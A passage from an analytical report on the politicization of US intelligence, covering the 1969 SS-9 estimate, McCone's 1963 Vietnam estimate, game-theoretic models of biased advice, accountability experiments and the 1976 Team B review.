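The contrast between 1964 and 1967 is real, but neither case fits the model cleanly. Rovner rates the 1964 commitment as extremely low because Johnson had not yet chosen a course of military escalation. Yet in January of that year, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a House committee that he could see no alternative to taking "all necessary measures within our capability" to prevent a communist victory. Rovner argues that the White House forced the CIA to give way in 1967, but the surviving cables mostly show generals and Robert Komer applying the pressure. General Abrams's worry about what reporters would conclude fits the model well, but there is less evidence about Johnson himself. If Wirtz's reading of 1967 were right, the comparison would have no case of politicization.

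### The SS-9 estimate

Nixon is a harder test because he despised the CIA. He thought its officers were arrogant northeastern liberals, disliked Helms, who was still its director, and believed that he and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, could do their own strategic analysis. For his first weeks in office he ignored the agency, as one might expect.

Nixon had inherited a dispute over missile defense. The Soviet Union had been building intercontinental missiles rapidly since 1965, and according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, Nixon learned on taking office that it had reached rough strategic parity with the United States. Johnson had ordered a system called Sentinel to protect cities against a small or accidental attack, but city residents did not want missile batteries near their homes, and prominent scientists doubted the system would work. Nixon's defense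 secretary, Melvin Laird, suspended Sentinel in February 1969, and on 14 March Nixon announced a replacement called Safeguard. Laird's deputy, Packard (1970), later recorded that Safeguard's first stated aim was to protect America's land-based missiles against a direct Soviet attack.

Nixon had now committed himself, and the Senate was almost evenly divided. He also had a reason to want Safeguard even if it did not work. History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration's Decision to Bully the CIA* says he meant to trade the system away in arms talks with Moscow. Internal papers that Rovner cites show White House officials discussing such a trade. Laird hinted at it publicly, arguing in a document held by the CIA that Safeguard gave the Russians "an added incentive" to negotiate. But Nixon could trade Safeguard only if Congress was willing to fund it, and the administration's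 main argument to Congress was the danger from a very large Soviet missile, the SS-9.

The newest version of the SS-9 carried several warheads. America's Minuteman missiles sat in separate hardened silos, so destroying each one took its own accurate hit. Warheads that scattered posed little threat to the silos, but if the Soviets could aim each warhead at a different target, a few hundred SS-9s might destroy most of the Minuteman force. The agencies' National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 1968 had concluded that the warheads could not be aimed separately and that the Soviet Union was not seeking a first-strike capability, meaning the ability to attack the United States without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A week after Nixon's announcement, Laird told a Senate committee that there was "no question" the Soviets wanted this capability.

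Soviet flight tests that spring sharpened the dispute. *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* (Laird, 1969), dated 21 April, drew the president's attention to new intelligence on missile testing. TRW, a private company, analyzed the tests and found that the warheads landed in a pattern resembling the layout of some Minuteman silos. The Pentagon argued that the Soviets could time the release of each warhead to achieve the same effect as aiming it.

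CIA's analysts replied that the missile was too inaccurate. According to the 1968 estimate, half of the SS-9's warheads would land within 0.5 to 0.75 nautical miles of the target. The administration assumed that this distance would shrink to 0.25 nautical miles by the mid-1970s, a figure it took from an advanced American missile then in testing. Later analyses put the SS-9's true figure at 0.72 to 1.06 nautical miles, so even the agencies had overestimated its accuracy. The first confirmed Soviet deployment of a missile with separately aimed warheads came in 1975.

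Rovner thinks both sides had a plausible case in 1969. CIA had underestimated the Soviet buildup after 1965, and the Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that by the mid-1970s the Soviets might be able to destroy 95 percent of America's land-based missiles. In Time's harsher account, Helms knew that the claim about the warheads was untrue and spent most of the year trying to persuade Nixon and Kissinger of this. CIA's *Defense Department 'White Paper' on the Safeguard ABM System*, a review of the Pentagon's published case, says that Laird took the high side of the agreed range when he projected about 400 SS-9s by the mid-1970s. In Senate testimony he gave a figure of 500.

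In April a member of Kissinger's staff warned him that the national estimates did "not altogether square" with Laird's statements. Helms had briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and its chairman, J. William Fulbright, who opposed Safeguard, was already saying he had heard nothing to support Laird. Kissinger set up a panel to "clarify the differences" between the Pentagon and the CIA. The CIA members complained that White House staff on the panel tried to sway their judgments. Laurence Lynn, who chaired the panel, answered that he was making each side sharpen its argument and that the CIA members were too sensitive to criticism. According to a senior CIA official, Kissinger also reminded Helms and the head of the estimates board what the president and the defense secretary had said, and asked, "are you telling me that you're going to argue with them?"

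The intelligence agencies held their position until August. On 12 June their heads reaffirmed that the SS-9's warheads could not be aimed separately. Six days later Grose reported in *Soviet Nuclear Intentions*, a New York Times article, that the agencies did not believe the Soviet Union was striving for a first-strike capability. The next day Nixon told a press conference that "new intelligence" had made Safeguard even more important. On 23 June Laird took Helms with him to Fulbright's committee, knowing that Helms would rather keep quiet than contradict him in public. On 6 August the Senate split 50–50, and the vice president broke the tie in favor of the first phase of Safeguard, which covered two of the twelve planned sites.

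Meanwhile, the agencies were drafting the next annual NIE, which their heads were due to approve on 28 August. One paragraph of the draft called it "highly unlikely" that the Soviets would try for a first-strike capability in the period it covered. The reasons given were that the cost would be prohibitive, that no combination of forces could counter every part of the American arsenal, and that the United States would notice the attempt and outmatch it. An adviser to the Defense Intelligence Agency urged a colleague of Helms to get the paragraph removed. One of Laird's assistants then asked Helms to remove it because "it contradicted the public position of the Secretary". Finally, Laird demanded the deletion himself, and Helms gave in. Helms later wrote that "not one of our analysts or weapons specialists" had agreed with the Pentagon.

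In the final version the drafters declined to estimate how far the buildup might go, and wrote that Soviet leaders would like "a substantial edge". Thomas Hughes, the outgoing head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, restored the original conclusions as a footnote, though it carries the acting director's name. CIA's analysts were furious, and felt that a footnote carried less weight than the main text.

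The evidence of politicization is very direct, since Helms described the demand and the reason for it in his memoirs. But the deletion fits poorly with one common description of the problem. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) says that politicized intelligence "presents findings with an unusual sense of certainty". Laird had a firm judgment removed and accepted an agnostic one in its place. He could do without the agencies' endorsement as long as they stopped contradicting him.

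The new text may also have departed less from the agencies' views than Rovner suggests. He writes that the prevailing view in the agencies was not that Soviet leaders wanted a substantial edge, but Grose reported in June that the agencies thought Moscow was probably aiming for more than parity in missile strength. The loss of the judgment about a first strike was more serious.

The timing partly supports the model. Nixon's administration largely ignored the CIA until the president had committed himself and the Senate opposition had formed, then began to pressure it within weeks. But Laird's demand came after the Senate vote. Rovner attributes this to the administration's continuing need for money for the other ten sites. That is reasonable, though the model would fit better if the demand had come while the vote was still in doubt.

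### Rival explanations

Earlier writers usually blamed politicization on closeness between intelligence officers and policymakers. Rodric Braithwaite, a former chairman of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, warned that intelligence officers lose their objectivity when they enter the "magic circle" of senior policymakers. Johnson's two cases fit this explanation. In 1964 he ignored the CIA, whose director, John McCone, was a conservative Republican on cold terms with him. By 1967 Helms had Johnson's respect and a regular seat at high-level discussions. But two years later, under Nixon, Helms was an unwelcome outsider and came under more explicit pressure than before. Closeness gives leaders the opportunity to press for an estimate, but it doesn't explain why they do so.

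The intelligence scholar Stephen Marrin turned the old dispute over how close agencies should be to policymakers into a testable claim that closer agencies are more likely to produce distorted analysis. Rovner tests this by comparing Nixon with Ford. A 1973 reorganization replaced the office that drafted the estimates and brought senior intelligence officers into closer contact with policymakers, so pressure should have been heavier under Ford in 1976 than under Nixon in 1969. Rovner finds that it was lighter. Laird demanded a deletion in 1969, whereas Ford authorized an outside team of hardliners to challenge the agencies' work, which signalled what he wanted without dictating any text.

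The same comparison counts against organizational dependence, the theory that agencies give in to whoever protects their budgets and standing. Congressional investigations into illegal spying at home had left the agencies badly in need of a protector by 1976, yet Ford pressed less directly than Nixon had. Dependence does seem to explain distortion inside the armed services, including two cases in which no president had to ask for it. George Allen recalled that in the early 1960s military analysts had to write "Headway Reports" on Vietnam that reported only signs of progress. The historians John Prados and Lawrence Freedman argue that Air Force intelligence gave higher estimates of Soviet forces than other agencies did because the Air Force wanted money for missiles and bombers.

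Dependence on the leader may also help explain why officials give way under pressure, which the oversell model largely does not address. Hughes, who restored the missing paragraph in 1969, was already leaving his job, so he may have had less reason to give way.

The personality theory is the hardest of these to test. Some accounts hold that Johnson needed emotional support for a painful war, and Nixon's suspicion of the CIA is well documented. Rovner's best reply is that personality stays the same while behavior changes. Johnson ignored unwelcome intelligence in 1964 but would not tolerate it in 1967, and Nixon's team went from ignoring the CIA to bullying it within a few months. Temperament could still affect how crudely a leader applies pressure.

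### How far the model reaches

Rovner says his cases include almost all the major American episodes of politicization over four decades. Five of the six ended in politicization. They are good evidence that commitment and opposition were present when leaders pressed, but they show little about how often leaders faced both, along with a dissenting agency, and left the estimate alone. Testing whether both conditions are necessary requires situations with only one of them, and the cases contain few. Nixon faced opposition without commitment for less than eight weeks, when his new administration had much else to do. The other examples are parts of 2002 in Washington and London.

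Commitment and opposition are also hard to measure without knowing the outcome. In Rovner's example, a poll shows public awareness of a dispute rising from 20 to 30 percent over two years. One leader might be alarmed by the increase, while another might notice that most people still know nothing about the dispute. Pressure before a commitment should count against Rovner's model, but he loosens this rule by allowing that leaders may drop hints early to make sure of support when they announce the policy. A stricter test would have one group of researchers score commitment and opposition from the public record, and another group, unaware of those scores, look for pressure in the intelligence files.

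The United States may also be an unusual place to develop such a theory. Bollfrass points out that in most democracies the intelligence services are an internal tool of the executive, while American agencies brief members of Congress separately, so members can check a president's claims. He thinks this makes American intelligence an especially tempting target. The SS-9 dispute supports his view, since Helms's briefing of Fulbright's committee helped Fulbright challenge Laird. A leader has less to fear from the agencies' dissent if the legislature never hears from them. Britain is the only other country in Rovner's sample, and the Mershon Center's summary of the later book mentions no others.

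Rovner limits the model to democracies. He accepts the political scientist Thomas Christensen's point that autocrats also exaggerate foreign threats to manage politics at home. But an autocrat's intelligence service has no reputation for independence, so its endorsement persuades few people, and by the model's logic the autocrat has less reason to demand a particular estimate. His analysts may still have more to fear from displeasing him than Helms had from displeasing Nixon, and could slant their work without being asked. A researcher who counted only episodes of pressure might then rate an autocracy's intelligence as less politicized than America's when it was more so.

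## How analysts shade judgments without being told to

Analysts can shade a judgment to suit their superiors without a demand like the one Laird made of Helms in 1969, a practice called anticipation. Pillar thinks most politicization of analysts' work happens this way. In his view, open demands are uncommon and often fail, because they are plainly improper and analysts can refuse them with a clear conscience. When analysts merely know what the president hopes to hear, there is no demand for them to refuse.

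Analysts learn policymakers' preferences in government meetings and from reactions to earlier papers. But Pillar says they learn them mostly from what leaders say in public about their aims and reasons, as any attentive citizen could.

### How a preference travels down an agency

An analyst who writes an unwelcome paper may receive a biting remark from a powerful person or get a reputation for not being a team player. The head of the agency may be shut out of policymakers' meetings or dismissed, and a dismissal shows everyone who remains which answers are dangerous. Agency heads feel this pressure first because they deal with policymakers face to face.

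Analysts feel pressure from policymakers through the way their agency judges success. Intelligence officers prize compliments from senior policymakers, and agencies measure their work by how much policymakers use and like it. Pillar complains that the compliments go mainly to papers that support the policy. A manager who expects trouble over an unwelcome draft asks harder questions about it, demands more proof and sends it back more often. Analysts then learn to be equally demanding of unwelcome evidence, soften their wording, or write about something else. Each of the manager's questions may be reasonable, but failing to ask the same questions about welcome drafts creates a bias.

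Resisting pressure also weakens an agency's standing. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau published a study showing that the war in Vietnam was going badly. Ford recounts that after a quarrel with the Pentagon, the secretary of state sent the defense secretary what amounted to an apology and promised that his department would not issue military appraisals without seeking the Pentagon's views. Although the study had been right about the trend, it left the bureau with less freedom to publish the next one.

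A policymaker's faint preference influences analysts most when the evidence is weak. In August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, analysts at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had to judge whether North Vietnam had attacked it again, along with a second destroyer. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The Johnson administration wanted to declare that an attack had occurred. The analysts reported one, and later research suggests they were wrong. Pillar uses the case to show how little influence it takes to change such a judgment, but the case can't show that the administration's preference changed this one. If the evidence was that evenly balanced, analysts who didn't know what the president wanted would still have reported an attack about half the time.

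### McCone sends back an estimate

A 1963 estimate is better evidence, because several drafts survive and the man who chaired its preparation described how he came to change it. In 1962 the Kennedy administration believed that South Vietnam was beating the communist insurgents, and began planning to withdraw most of its roughly 10,000 military advisers by the end of 1965. John McCone, the CIA director, doubted at the time that the war was going so well. He told the defense secretary in June 1962 that American efforts were "merely chipping away at the toe of the glacier from the North".

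That autumn the CIA's estimating office began a National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 53-63, on South Vietnam's prospects. Ford wrote the first drafts with George Carver, who later negotiated the order-of-battle deal in Saigon. Willard Matthias chaired the work for the Board of National Estimates, which reviewed the staff's drafts. The fullest accounts are Ford's history and Matthias's *How Three Estimates Went Wrong*, a secret 1968 article for the CIA's journal. Both were written by men whose original text was rejected.

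Both accounts say the softening began before McCone saw any draft. The staff had concluded that the struggle "at best will be protracted and costly". The Board replaced this with a judgment that, with American help, South Vietnam stood a good chance of at least containing the communists militarily. It added that there was little hope of lasting improvement unless President Ngo Dinh Diem's government radically changed its methods. Matthias thought this was a mistake because it turned a warning about a long war into an indictment of Diem, and the State Department's representative objected to it. Ford prints the staff's gloomier sentence as part of the text that reached the agency heads in late February. But the sentence does not appear in the conclusions of the 14 February draft of CIA's *Prospects in South Vietnam* (1963), and Matthias says the Board had already cut it.

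On 27 February, in front of officials from all the agencies, McCone rebuked Sherman Kent, who ran the office, for an estimate that differed so much from the views of "the people who know Vietnam best". He told Kent to consult them and revise it. Nearly all the people he named were running or advising on the American program. They included the Army's chief of staff, General Earle Wheeler; Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in the Pacific; General Paul Harkins, the commander in Saigon; and General Victor Krulak, the Pentagon's chief counterinsurgency officer.

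Harkins wanted the estimate to acknowledge "steady and notable progress". Wheeler said the criticism of South Vietnamese military leadership was overstated and that the American advisory team was very sensitive about it. Felt objected that Radio Hanoi also accused the South Vietnamese army of brutality, and said the estimate should not repeat the charge. Krulak did not doubt that soldiers mistreated peasants, but thought this was to be expected in East Asia. Carver replied in a memorandum to Kent that military intelligence officers in Washington had heard the same criticisms from almost every officer they interviewed on his return from the field. He added that such views seldom appeared in official correspondence from Saigon.

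Ford describes the officials as universally critical of the draft, but Matthias remembered the four who met with the Board in person as milder. They called individual sentences "too pessimistic" without explaining why, and seemed as reluctant to attack the main judgments as to endorse them. He did not think any of them meant to mislead. They were all committed to the existing policy to some degree, and none was free to view it with detachment.

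The staff still wanted to hold its ground, but Matthias wrote that he had become "inclined to shade the estimate in a more optimistic direction". He had begun to think the draft was too gloomy. He also had a new deadline, and feared that McCone would reject the original text or that the agency heads would rewrite it into something worse. He does not say how much these practical worries influenced him compared with his changed view of the draft, and he may not have known.

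| | Staff's draft | Board's draft, 14 February | Approved estimate, 17 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Course of the war** | Impossible to say which way the tide is running | No adequate basis for judging which way the tide is running | Communist progress "has been blunted" and the situation is improving |
| **Military leadership** | Lacking in firmness and aggression at all levels | The same | Too few experienced, aggressive leaders, especially in the lower ranks of command |
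| **Military prospects** | Containment might be possible with great American effort | A good chance of at least containing the communists, with American help | The communists can be contained, if outside support for them does not greatly increase |
| **Longer term** | Protracted and costly; years of effort even after radical reform | Little hope of lasting improvement without radical change in Diem's methods | No quick end in sight; lasting political stability doubtful |

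McCone's intervention changed the first row most. The Board had already changed its position on containment considerably before he spoke. The drafters also resisted some of the advice. Krulak had told them that the government's military capabilities had "increased markedly" and that the insurgents' had probably not kept pace. In the approved text of CIA's *Prospects in South Vietnam* (1963), they accepted the first claim but added that the insurgents' capabilities had increased markedly too.

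The analysts revising the estimate kept its admission that nobody had a satisfactory objective way of telling how the war was going. But they moved it from the conclusions to the twenty-seventh paragraph and put it in an "although" clause before the judgment that things were improving. Pillar argues that changing placement and sentence order is the easiest way for analysts to satisfy a policymaker, because they can tell themselves that the underlying judgment has not changed. Readers may come away with a much simpler message. In September McCone told President Kennedy that the estimate had "indicated we could win".

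Three weeks after the agencies issued the estimate, antigovernment riots broke out in the city of Hue. By November Diem was dead and his government had fallen. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, later concluded that the estimators had been wrong and, more importantly, influential. McCone apologized to Kent for letting program officials push for optimistic judgments of their own progress in the draft, and promised not to do it again. Ford dates the apology to some months later, while Matthias remembered McCone openly expressing regret about a year after the estimate. McCone seems to have kept his promise. According to a CIA history of his tenure, *The Saga in Southeast Asia Continues*, he approved a series of pessimistic assessments in late 1964 without trying to change their tone.

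Neither Ford nor Matthias reports that anyone in the White House asked McCone to intervene. Ford thinks he did so mainly because of Cuba. In September 1962 the Board had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles there, a failure that Kent examined in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), and McCone was still being heavily criticized for issuing that estimate. Issuing a new one that contradicted the president's leading advisers would have made his position worse. McCone also played golf with Krulak and respected the opinion of former President Eisenhower, who believed the war was going well.

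Cuba also supports a kinder reading. McCone had suspected the missiles when his Board had not, so he had reason to doubt its judgment. The office had been pessimistic about Indochina since at least 1952, and a director might reasonably have wondered whether this had become a habit. Ford notes in *Unpopular Pessimism* (2024) that some of the CIA's operations officers enthusiastically shared the White House's more hopeful outlook. American helicopters and training had brought some real military gains in 1962. Chester Cooper, the CIA officer whom McCone sent to Saigon to look around, also found the draft too pessimistic.

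McCone was therefore entitled to have the draft checked, but he chose the wrong people to do it. Two weeks before the meeting, the estimating office had complained that reports from the field played up progress and that their summaries were more optimistic than their details. McCone sent the estimate for correction to men who were responsible for those reports or relied on them. *Waging Camelot's Counterinsurgencies (II)*, the Vietnam chapter of the same CIA history of his tenure, concludes that he "compromised the objectivity of Agency analysis".

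### Advice from people with a stake

Harkins and Krulak had a program to defend. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives economists' standard account of how much a decision maker can learn from such advisers. In the model, an adviser knows something that the decision maker does not and sends a message about it. The decision maker, who knows which way the adviser leans, then takes an action that affects them both.

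Suppose an adviser always wants a decision maker to act on a figure somewhat below the true one. If the decision maker believed exact figures, the adviser would understate them. The decision maker would learn to add the difference back, and the adviser would have to understate by more, so exact figures would stop being believable. Crawford and Sobel prove that the adviser can still credibly report which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, the decision maker does better the closer the two people's preferences are.

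An invented example shows how much information is lost. An enemy force may be any size from 200,000 to 600,000, with every size equally likely, and the adviser wants the leader to act on a number 40,000 below the truth. For both of them, the harm from a miss grows with the square of its size. The most the adviser can credibly say is whether the force is below or above 480,000. The leader then acts on the middle of the reported range, which is 340,000 or 540,000. If the force is exactly 480,000, the adviser has no reason to prefer either message, because the number he wants the leader to act on, 440,000, is halfway between those two. The adviser prefers the low message for a smaller force and the high message for a larger one, so both messages are honest. If the adviser wanted a number 100,000 below the truth, no message would carry any information. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2006) state the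 general rule that, on a single question, such talk is informative only if the adviser's incentive to exaggerate is not too large.

Matthias drew a stricter lesson from 1963, which was to shun the advice of people committed to a policy. Under the model, the Board could have listened to Harkins and discounted what he said. It had little excuse for failing to do so, since everyone involved knew what his job was.

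Matthias's own conduct is closer to the later model in *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013). In that model, an adviser wants one of several projects to go ahead, while the decision maker may prefer to reject them all. The adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better to the decision maker, even when another would benefit them both more. Matthias similarly gave up part of his judgment to get an estimate approved at all.

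### Why subordinates agree with the boss

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why subordinates conform even when the boss wants the truth. In the model, as summarized in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss needs to estimate some number and has her own rough estimate. An employee can investigate the number, and the harder he works, the more accurate his results. The boss wants to reward hard work but cannot observe it, and if nobody will ever learn the true number, she cannot reward accuracy either.

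A boss who cannot check an employee's answer directly can only compare it with her own estimate. This is a sensible test up to a point, because careful work tends to bring an answer closer to the truth, and her estimate is also somewhere near it. But an employee who can guess her estimate will move his answer toward it, and she loses some of the independent information she was paying for. This can happen even if the boss is not vain and the employee is not timid. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest.

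McCone was in this boss's position in February 1963. Nobody could check who was winning a guerrilla war, so he judged the draft by how closely it matched the opinions of people he trusted.

Events eventually test many intelligence judgments, as the Tet Offensive partly tested the count of enemy forces. The following example, invented for this report, adds that possibility. An enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an analyst's evidence points the right way 80 percent of the time. The analyst gains 10 points for a correct report if events later check it, which happens with probability *v*. The analyst always loses 1 point for reporting "strong", because the leader does not want to hear it.

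Suppose the evidence points to a strong enemy, and *v* is the chance that anyone will check. An analyst who reports "strong" has an 80 percent chance of being right and can expect 0.8 × 10 × *v* − 1. One who reports "weak" has a 20 percent chance of being right and can expect 0.2 × 10 × *v*. The honest report is therefore the better choice only if 0.6 × 10 × *v* exceeds 1, or *v* exceeds 1/6. An analyst who thinks *v* is below about 17 percent does better to report "weak".

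If half of the analysts who see evidence of strength think so, 100 such cases turn out like this:

| | Enemy strong | Enemy weak | Chance that the enemy is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All analysts honest, report "weak" | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| All analysts honest, report "strong" | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Half shade, report "weak" | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Half shade, report "strong" | 20 | 5 | 80% |

A leader who trusts a report that the enemy is weak assumes a 20 percent chance of facing a strong enemy, when the chance is really 40 percent. A leader who knows how many analysts shade their reports can estimate the 40 percent correctly, but the report has still lost most of its value, since the chance was 50 percent without it. Reports of a strong enemy are as reliable as before, but there are half as many.

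The quality of the evidence matters as much as the chance of a check. If the evidence were right only 55 percent of the time, an honest analyst would break even if a check were certain and lose otherwise. This is Pillar's coin toss, where a small preference is enough to sway the judgment. If an earlier quarrel raised the penalty for displeasing the leader from 1 to 2, an analyst with the original evidence would gain from honesty only if the chance of a check were above 1/3.

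### Experiments on justifying an opinion

The analyst in this calculation knows the truth and misreports it. Psychologists have tested whether people do something similar when they expect to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they know, and whether that expectation changes what they think as well as what they say.

Philip Tetlock, in *Accountability and Complexity of Thought* (1983), asked people for their views on affirmative action, capital punishment and defense spending. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous. Others expected to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Participants who were told the listener's politics gave answers closer to that person's views. Those who weren't told considered more sides of each question than any other group.

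In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked some participants to state their attitudes before listing their thoughts and others to state them afterwards. Participants who had not yet stated their attitudes shifted toward the listener's views if they knew them, and thought more self-critically if they didn't. Those who had already taken a position mostly thought of reasons to defend it.

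People may shift their answers on a questionnaire only out of politeness. T. Jeffrey Wilks studied a task closer to an analyst's work in *Predecisional Distortion of Evidence as a Consequence of Real-Time Audit Review* (2002). He asked auditors to judge whether a company was likely to survive. Some learned the view of the partner in charge before they weighed the evidence, and others only afterwards. Those who learned it first read the evidence as more favorable to the partner's view. Both groups could have adjusted their conclusions to please the partner, so the difference suggests that learning the view early affected how auditors read the evidence. Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) offers a theoretical reason why such distortion might spread through an organization. In his model, people care in advance about how things will turn out, choose how to interpret and remember bad news, and influence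 one another's choices.

These results fit Matthias's account of 1963, but they do not show how large the effect is in an intelligence agency. Tetlock's participants were giving opinions on questions with no correct answer, to a stranger they would not work for. Analysts must base their judgments on evidence, their colleagues can object, and Pillar thinks professional pride makes many of them resist open pressure. But their careers are also at stake, and they may write for the same superiors for years, which could make the effect stronger than in the laboratory. Wilks's auditors are more like analysts because they have professional standards and a boss, though that boss is an audit partner rather than a president defending a war. Tetlock also found a benefit from facing a listener whose views are unknown, but this is the hardest condition to reproduce in an agency, because analysts can usually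 learn their listener's views from the news.

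## Claims that analysts are biased, and outside reviews of their work

Analysts who guess at a leader's wishes slant their judgments toward the leader's policy. Analysts who dislike the policy may slant their judgments against it, which is called bottom-up politicization. A leader who suspects this can ask outsiders to check the analysts' work. An outside review can introduce a slant as well as correct one, because a leader who merely dislikes an estimate also has reason to call the analysts biased.

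Critics have as much trouble proving bias among analysts as any other kind, but an outside review of the analysts' work is often easier to judge. Much depends on who picked the reviewers, whether readers can still find the original judgment and any dissents, and whether the reviewers applied a standard written before the dispute began.

Even reviewers who make only accurate corrections can bias the analysis if they look only for errors in one direction. Suppose analysts have made 100 judgments about a foreign threat, of which 60 are right, 20 understate the threat and 20 overstate it. A leader asks reviewers to look for complacency, and they correct 10 of the understatements. Errors fall from 40 to 30, but two-thirds of the remaining errors overstate the threat, up from half.

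### Team B

In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed with some reason that the agencies' annual estimates underrated the growth of Soviet strategic weapons. Senator Malcolm Wallop reviewed the record in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The estimators had first judged that the Soviet Union would not try to build as many missiles as the United States, and then that it would not go far beyond the American number. Both judgments were wrong. Wallop counted ten years of such errors, but the annual estimates repeated one mistaken assumption, so they are closer to one error than to ten.

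The board's chairman, George Anderson, wrote to President Ford in August 1975 to propose a "competitive analysis" by outsiders. William Colby, then CIA director, put off the proposal with the unanimous support of the other agency heads. He suggested that the board first examine an estimate already in preparation. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. Rovner counts the exercise as indirect pressure by the Ford administration, consistent with his oversell model.

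Bush set up three outside panels, and members of the board helped choose the panelists. Two panels dealt with technical questions. The third, which is what people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its other members included Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Daniel Graham, who had run MACV's estimates in Saigon during the order-of-battle dispute. According to CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes opened by handing out a letter from Robert Galvin that set out the purpose of the exercise. Galvin belonged to the board's committee on the estimates, so the people who had complained about the estimates also defined the purpose of the review.

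Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the panel's members were experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their mandate was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates held and, if so, to explain why the estimators had gone wrong. This was a question for an advocate, because the evidence on Soviet intentions was ambiguous enough for a capable panel to make a good case for several answers. Nobody asked another panel whether Soviet aims might be more modest than the estimates held.

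Team B's members had at most twelve weeks. They read the agencies' data, reviewed estimates going back to 1962, and wrote ten papers on subjects such as civil defense, mobile missiles and the Backfire bomber. They mainly criticized "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders would behave as American leaders would in their place. They thought the estimators relied too heavily on satellites and other technical collection and, where evidence of Soviet intentions was missing, assumed that Soviet leaders shared the American belief that nuclear war would be mutual suicide and nuclear weapons were useful only for deterrence. Team B looked at Soviet doctrine and past behavior instead. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking superiority, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

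Team B's criticism of mirror-imaging was serious, but its alternative was hard to test. The panel attributed Soviet caution to a realistic reading of the current balance of power and expected Soviet leaders to grow bolder as the balance shifted in their favor, so neither caution nor boldness could have counted against its view.

Team B also accused the estimators of political bias. It wrote that they sometimes showed "an evident inclination to minimize" the Soviet buildup because of its implications for arms talks, opinion in Congress and détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. It did not claim proof that anyone had ordered these judgments, and attributed them mainly to the estimators' awareness of the policy issues at stake. Since détente was the Ford administration's policy, such bias would have been closer to anticipating policymakers' wishes than to bottom-up politicization.

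### What Team B changed, and whether it was right

The two technical panels worked well with the agencies, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found a real give-and-take between them. The meetings on Soviet objectives were less productive. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with prestigious and articulate opponents. In December 1976 the New York Times reported that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", but the committee called that report incorrect.

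The estimates did change in tone and layout. Wallop noted that dissenters could now set out their views in parallel text instead of small footnotes, although he attributed this to the pressure of events. One estimate from the period, published by the Office of the Historian, presents both the view that Soviet leaders considered decisive superiority a practical objective and expected to move closer to it over the next ten years, and the view that they regarded the question as much more open. Presenting both views served readers better than the SS-9 compromise of 1969, when Laird had an unwelcome judgment removed from the main text.

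Senator Gary Hart, who wrote separately from the committee's majority, thought the exercise was "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies already had procedures for dissent, and that the Defense Department had supplied more of the official estimators in 1976 than either the CIA or the State Department. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes Paul Warnke, an arms control official, as saying that the panel consisted entirely of people who had "made careers of viewing the Soviet menace with alarm".

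Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection, arguing that because the board wanted to know why past estimates had been misleading, it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Americans had made the opposite error around 1960, when they feared a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor, and Moynihan said that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the gap. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative. Wallop objected that the committee had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, and that nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

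Pipes (1986) defended the exercise ten years later in *Team B*. He blamed American scientists for persuading the government that nuclear weapons were useful only as a deterrent. He argued that Soviet military journals, which were strictly censored and so reflected official views, described these weapons as the key to victory. He also argued that the newest Soviet missiles were so large and accurate that they could only be meant to destroy America's means of retaliation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments of adversaries.

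Team B's forecast for the Backfire bomber is the firmest test of its work because bombers could be counted. *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a critic's opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, says the panel predicted that the Soviets would have 500 of them by 1984, more than twice the 235 they had deployed. Team B's claims about what Soviet leaders believed are much harder to check. The Soviets did not attack between 1980 and 1983, but the United States was rearming by then, so the lack of an attack does not settle whether the panel's warning was right.

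Moynihan was right that a panel of doubters may find faults that a balanced panel would miss. But he and Pipes both offered weak evidence that Team B had been correct. Moynihan observed that its views had gone "from heresy to respectability" in official Washington within about a year, and Pipes cited a defense secretary who later spoke of prevailing in a nuclear war. Estimates are meant to inform policymakers' opinions, so those opinions can't show whether an estimate was correct. Moynihan also proposed judging a line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained events, which is a better standard, and Team B's Backfire forecast fails it.

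The committee considered outside criticism of the estimates legitimate and useful, but found that the choice of members had predetermined the panel's conclusions on Soviet objectives. That judgment seems fair. Team B's report was still valuable as an argument for one side, and it carried a note at the front that it was not coordinated intelligence. The public did not get this warning when unknown people leaked garbled, one-sided versions to the press.

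### The 2020 election: bias from below and pressure from above

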